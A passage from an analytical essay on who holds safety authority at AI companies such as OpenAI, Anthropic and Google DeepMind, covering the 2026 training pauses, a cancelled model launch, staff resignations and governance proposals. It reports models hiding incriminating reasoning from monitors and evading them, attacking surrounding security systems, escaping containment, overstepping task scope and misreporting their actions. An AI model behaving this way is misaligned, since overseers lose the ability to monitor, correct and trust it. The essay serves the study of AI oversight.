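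Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that they could verify.

A board seat protects him from some of the pressures on Jain. He has no launch to deliver, and he doesn't depend on a superior's goodwill for a department's budget. He has also been away from OpenAI's research for more than five years, although some of the training methods he must now assess grew out of his work there. Some commercial interest remains, because the Foundation owns a large stake in the company.

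In exchange, he gets less information and gets it later. Jain can hear about a worrying test result the same afternoon, while a director may hear about it at the next briefing, in whatever form the executives choose. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, as opposed to the Foundation's.

Christiano also left a record of what he believed before the role could influence him, by publishing his estimates on the day he announced the appointment. If he estimates a much lower risk in a year, outsiders can ask what evidence changed his mind. A lower estimate could still be reasonable, since he will have seen private evidence by then, but he would have to explain it.

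### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed the work piece by piece. On 7 August, OpenAI announced the finding about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

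On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. The company did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. The Preparedness Framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both during development and before release, and the company judged that Astra had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided fairly good evidence for this. In tests where the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, the previous model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help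 with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. The company watches for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to get past the monitors, it sometimes could. A reasonable person could have approved this model or asked for another month, so even a slight wish to launch could decide the outcome.

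The second pause came in late September, after another model escaped from a restricted training environment. It covered training, tests and any use of tools by the company's most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, but would not train the model involved any further.

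On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had missed the company's safety standards (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Customers had expected the model in October. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). It was worse at staying within the scope of its task and at telling users accurately what it had done.

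### Who made the decisions?

OpenAI has mostly described these decisions as its own, without naming the people who made them.

| Announced in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI, in a post with no named author |
| 18 August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with the largest run on hold | Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki |
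| Late September | Pause training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI, in an incident report |
| 28 September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain |

The company's framework gives its leadership the final say, so in August Altman or executives close to him probably had it. He defended the slowdown as if it were his own decision. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* quotes him as calling it "a good time to slow down" and attributing the decision to research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment". The government doesn't seem to have ordered the slowdown. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

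The cancellation in September is the best evidence that safety staff can prevail at OpenAI. The model failed tests that Jain's department ran or relied on, and the company dropped a product it had been expected to sell within weeks. The safety teams had moved under Glaese more than two months earlier, so the merger had not stopped bad results from reaching whoever made the decision.

However, Jain may not have had to overrule or persuade anybody. There are no reports that Glaese, Chen or Altman wanted to release the model anyway. If they all agreed after seeing the results, the outcome would have been the same whether the head of safety was independent or powerless. OpenAI also gave up less than it seemed to, because it had released the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and could keep selling it. A harder test would be a model with ambiguous results, a large lead over its rivals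 and no acceptable predecessor to sell instead.

Pressure from other employees may have mattered as much as advice from the safety department. Over the summer, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff prevailed through the threat of resignation rather than their reporting line.

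Pachocki signed the letter too, though as chief scientist he has as much reason as anyone to want the next model finished. Disagreements about speed and caution therefore don't always divide research executives from safety staff.

OpenAI has delegated one power to stop work more clearly. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August, a serious alert during training goes to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They don't need to show that the model is dangerous, whereas Robert Lund thought he had to show that launching Challenger was unsafe. The published rule doesn't specify what happens if the safety team wants to stop and the research team wants to continue.

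### Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had concluded that the company's safety rules were not the main problem, although he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

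Robinson blamed the company's culture, which he called broken, rather than his colleagues' judgement or motives. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described them as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". His complaint was not that promotion had corrupted experts.

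His main argument was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson thought this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. If each launch had a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of at least one serious failure over 12 launches would be more than one in five. A company can accept that risk when a failure means an embarrassing chatbot, but not when it means a model that hacks into hospitals.

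An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The cancelled launch and the two pauses support that reply, since the company lost time and money by them. They are a weaker answer to Robinson, because OpenAI adopted both pauses after a model had already escaped, which is still trial and error, even if conscientious.

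The cancellation is better evidence against him, because the company caught the problem before the public had the model. Robinson presumably knew about it when his essay appeared, though he may have written most of the essay earlier. A week later he still called the culture broken in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Like Linda Peeno, who turned against the insurance industry, Robinson is a critic with inside knowledge, but he saw only part of the company. Some online commenters replied that people who resign from AI companies on principle should disclose how many shares they own, since candour is easier for the rich. If wealth does make candour easier, employees who haven't yet made their money may be withholding criticism.

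Employees may have had another reason to keep quiet that week. On 2 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three of OpenAI's safety researchers had left. OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson. Achiam, who had left in July, accepted that safety researchers should not disclose technical secrets, but argued that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify dismissals this damaging. Staff can't easily tell from a vague accusation which warnings are safe to share.

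Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI's protections only partly worked when a model escaped on 20 September. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

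## Rules and proposals for safety authority in AI companies

David Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, but most outside proposals for organising safety authority in these companies borrow from banks. Researchers have suggested risk officers, internal auditors and fixed limits on risk. European and American rules now include some of these ideas, but not always those that would change who holds the top safety job.

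### A bank's structure for an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would do what if an AI company divided the control of risk as banks do. Managers of research and products would be responsible for the risks they create, with the chief scientist or chief technology officer at the top. A chief risk officer (CRO), along with legal and compliance staff, would help and challenge them. Internal auditors would check everybody's work and report to the board.

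Under this plan, Jared Kaplan, as chief science officer, could answer for the risks of Anthropic's research, but someone else would have to challenge him. Schuett also advises against giving the challenger's job to a technical safety team, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which one department both makes models safer and tests them. But a risk manager from a bank might not understand the test results, and critics cited by Schuett say that risk staff in other industries often lack the skills to challenge the business.

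Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, even though three-quarters of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisations used them. Credit Suisse had them and still made its loss on Archegos. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. In a study of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. But a manager who has just passed an audit may think risk has fallen when it hasn't.

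Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a head of audit would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of the risks. Pausing a model costs so much that the staff involved have strong reasons to find its safeguards adequate. An auditor could sit in when they discuss the test results and look for tests that nobody ran. The auditor would also ask what justified any change in a risk estimate, which might catch one that was lowered without new evidence. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

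Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model with audits of how a company makes decisions, such as who can override a safety control. They think audits of decision-making are cheaper and go out of date more slowly, because governance changes less often than models do. The claim that governance changes less often looks less certain after 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI changed their governance arrangements.

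### What experts agreed on in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 50 practices that AI companies might adopt. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of them from AI companies. Of the 38 who answered the question about a chief risk officer, 30 agreed that companies should have one and only one disagreed. An internal audit team independent of senior management had 86% support, and a board risk committee had 81%.

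The 79% support for a CRO was below the 85% average for the whole list. Nearly everything on the list was popular, and the researchers suspect that the abstract wording helped. The survey described a CRO only as a senior executive responsible for risk management, so people could agree whether they wanted a chief scientist to do the job or wanted chief scientists barred from it. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

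Respondents from AI companies supported the 50 practices more strongly overall than academics or people from civil society did. But they gave less support to pausing development when a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Role conflict might explain this, since people may hesitate to support the rule that would cost their employer most. However, the gap wasn't statistically significant, and respondents from AI companies may have known more about how hard it is to tell when a capability is dangerous enough to justify a pause.

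### Fixing the limit in advance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that before a company finishes training a model, it should set a limit on the risk it will tolerate. Ideally a regulator would set the limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The company would then work out which test results call for stronger safeguards, and how well those safeguards must work.

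A 2% limit on the risk of fire would stop a bicycle engineer who wants to launch despite believing the risk is 3%, but not one whose estimate has slipped to 1%. The limit could also make such slips more likely, because anyone who wants to launch would have to argue for a low estimate. GovAI sees this problem in Anthropic's old promise to pause, because the promise gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

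AI companies also have a lot of freedom in how they justify deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes guidance on turning risk analysis into a case for deployment as still underdeveloped.

### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies name the person responsible for each consequential decision. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead would challenge it beforehand, and companies would publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A power to stop would count as real only if the company had used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

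OpenAI has used such a power to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't named the person who decided. Anthropic says which two executives approve a model, but it doesn't seem to publish how often a challenge has changed their minds.

The paper's example of a good rule is a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch. Such a rule can still fail, as it did with Challenger, when Thiokol said no and its managers then met in private and changed the answer. The paper also reviews fifty older safeguards, from referees to second signatures, and finds that almost all began as one small rule. This is encouraging, but the safeguards on the list are famous ones, so it leaves out the small rules that came to nothing.

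Another proposal is that companies publish how long it takes to build each model and how long it takes to check it. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models did not appear until November. A review that takes this long is too late to stop the decision it examines, though it can inform the next one.

Counting job titles is an easy but less informative way to assess safety authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they have an executive risk officer with enough resources. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% on this criterion because its framework mentioned only related posts. Yet the board that oversees its frontier models consisted of two heads of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the company's top lawyer. Their titles suggest that none of them was responsible for delivering a model.

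### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. One commitment concerns responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must decide who assesses whether their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

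The code comes closer than the American laws to forbidding combined roles. In one arrangement that it says meets the commitment, executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors them and is not also responsible for research or product development. The code strongly suggests this separation but does not require it, since a company may still argue that some other arrangement meets the commitment.

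Kaplan at Anthropic or Mia Glaese at OpenAI could own risks under this arrangement, but neither could be the monitor. Their companies may have given that job to someone else. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, according to GovAI. But the code doesn't give the monitor a veto, so a company could appoint an independent monitor for the regulators and leave the final decision on a model with a research executive.

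### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that makes sure they follow it. The law doesn't restrict who may hold safety posts, so a company could apparently put its head of sales in charge of safety if it described the arrangement accurately.

The law does more to protect staff who report dangers. A developer may not punish a safety employee for reporting to managers or the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

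These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A tester who finds a dangerous capability is covered, but an engineer who finds one while training a model might not be. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have been covered. He and Anthropic also seem to have disagreed openly about how much risk to accept, and the protections are better suited to cases where a danger is concealed.

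New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but designating them doesn't keep them separate from research. Lawmakers dropped whistleblower protections from an early draft, so employees rely mainly on the state's general labour law. Like California's law, the Act doesn't forbid combined roles.

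The industry may write the next set of rules itself. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could adopt a rule against combined roles, but two of the three companies would then have to reorganise.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees, whereas Anthropic has a named officer. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. One or more councils then review and approve the plan, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council from the wider company.

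In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, who ran the company's responsibility work. Schuett describes that council as mostly concerned with upholding Google's ethical principles for AI.

Some council members therefore have combined roles, but none of them has to decide alone. This helps if their interests differ, since an operating chief who wants to launch still has to persuade a colleague who doesn't. It helps much less if they all want to launch. A council can also leave no single person to blame, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a named person.

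### Whether safety experts should stay

All these proposals assume that good people will take the jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked them not to in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model.

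Bengio also describes his own past as a case of motivated reasoning. He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was a professor with no product to launch, so if he is right about himself, an expert can play down a danger without being an executive. He now has an interest in the outcome too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire the people who leave.

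Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. That is the main argument for staying, and Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation for much the same reason. Another argument is that resignations can leave the remaining objectors outnumbered. If six of a company's ten safety reviewers would object to a doubtful model and three of those six resign, the objectors go from a majority to a minority of three in seven.

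But none of this matters unless insiders use their influence. Coxon told *TIME*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as they could. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners yet, but feared that competition could eventually make it.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes choosing a middle position by moving to METR. People there can see some of the private evidence without depending on the company for promotion, but they can't stop a launch.

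*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would put profits first, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

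Other insiders describe their leaders differently. Fortune (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. These accounts may be compatible, since an executive who is frightened but carries on could easily look out of touch to an employee who would stop. It's also possible that senior researchers are worried and the people above them are not. Two dozen sources can't settle this, particularly as the most worried employees are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter.

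According to Mills, staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would avoid some dangers of a public release, but an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The experts surveyed in 2023 gave less support to treating internal use as strictly as public release, which averaged 1.0 on their scale, than to risk assessment before deployment, which averaged 1.9. GovAI has suggested that Anthropic's board should have to sign off before the company deploys its most capable models. If that rule covered only public releases, the board would have no say over a model that the company kept for its own research.
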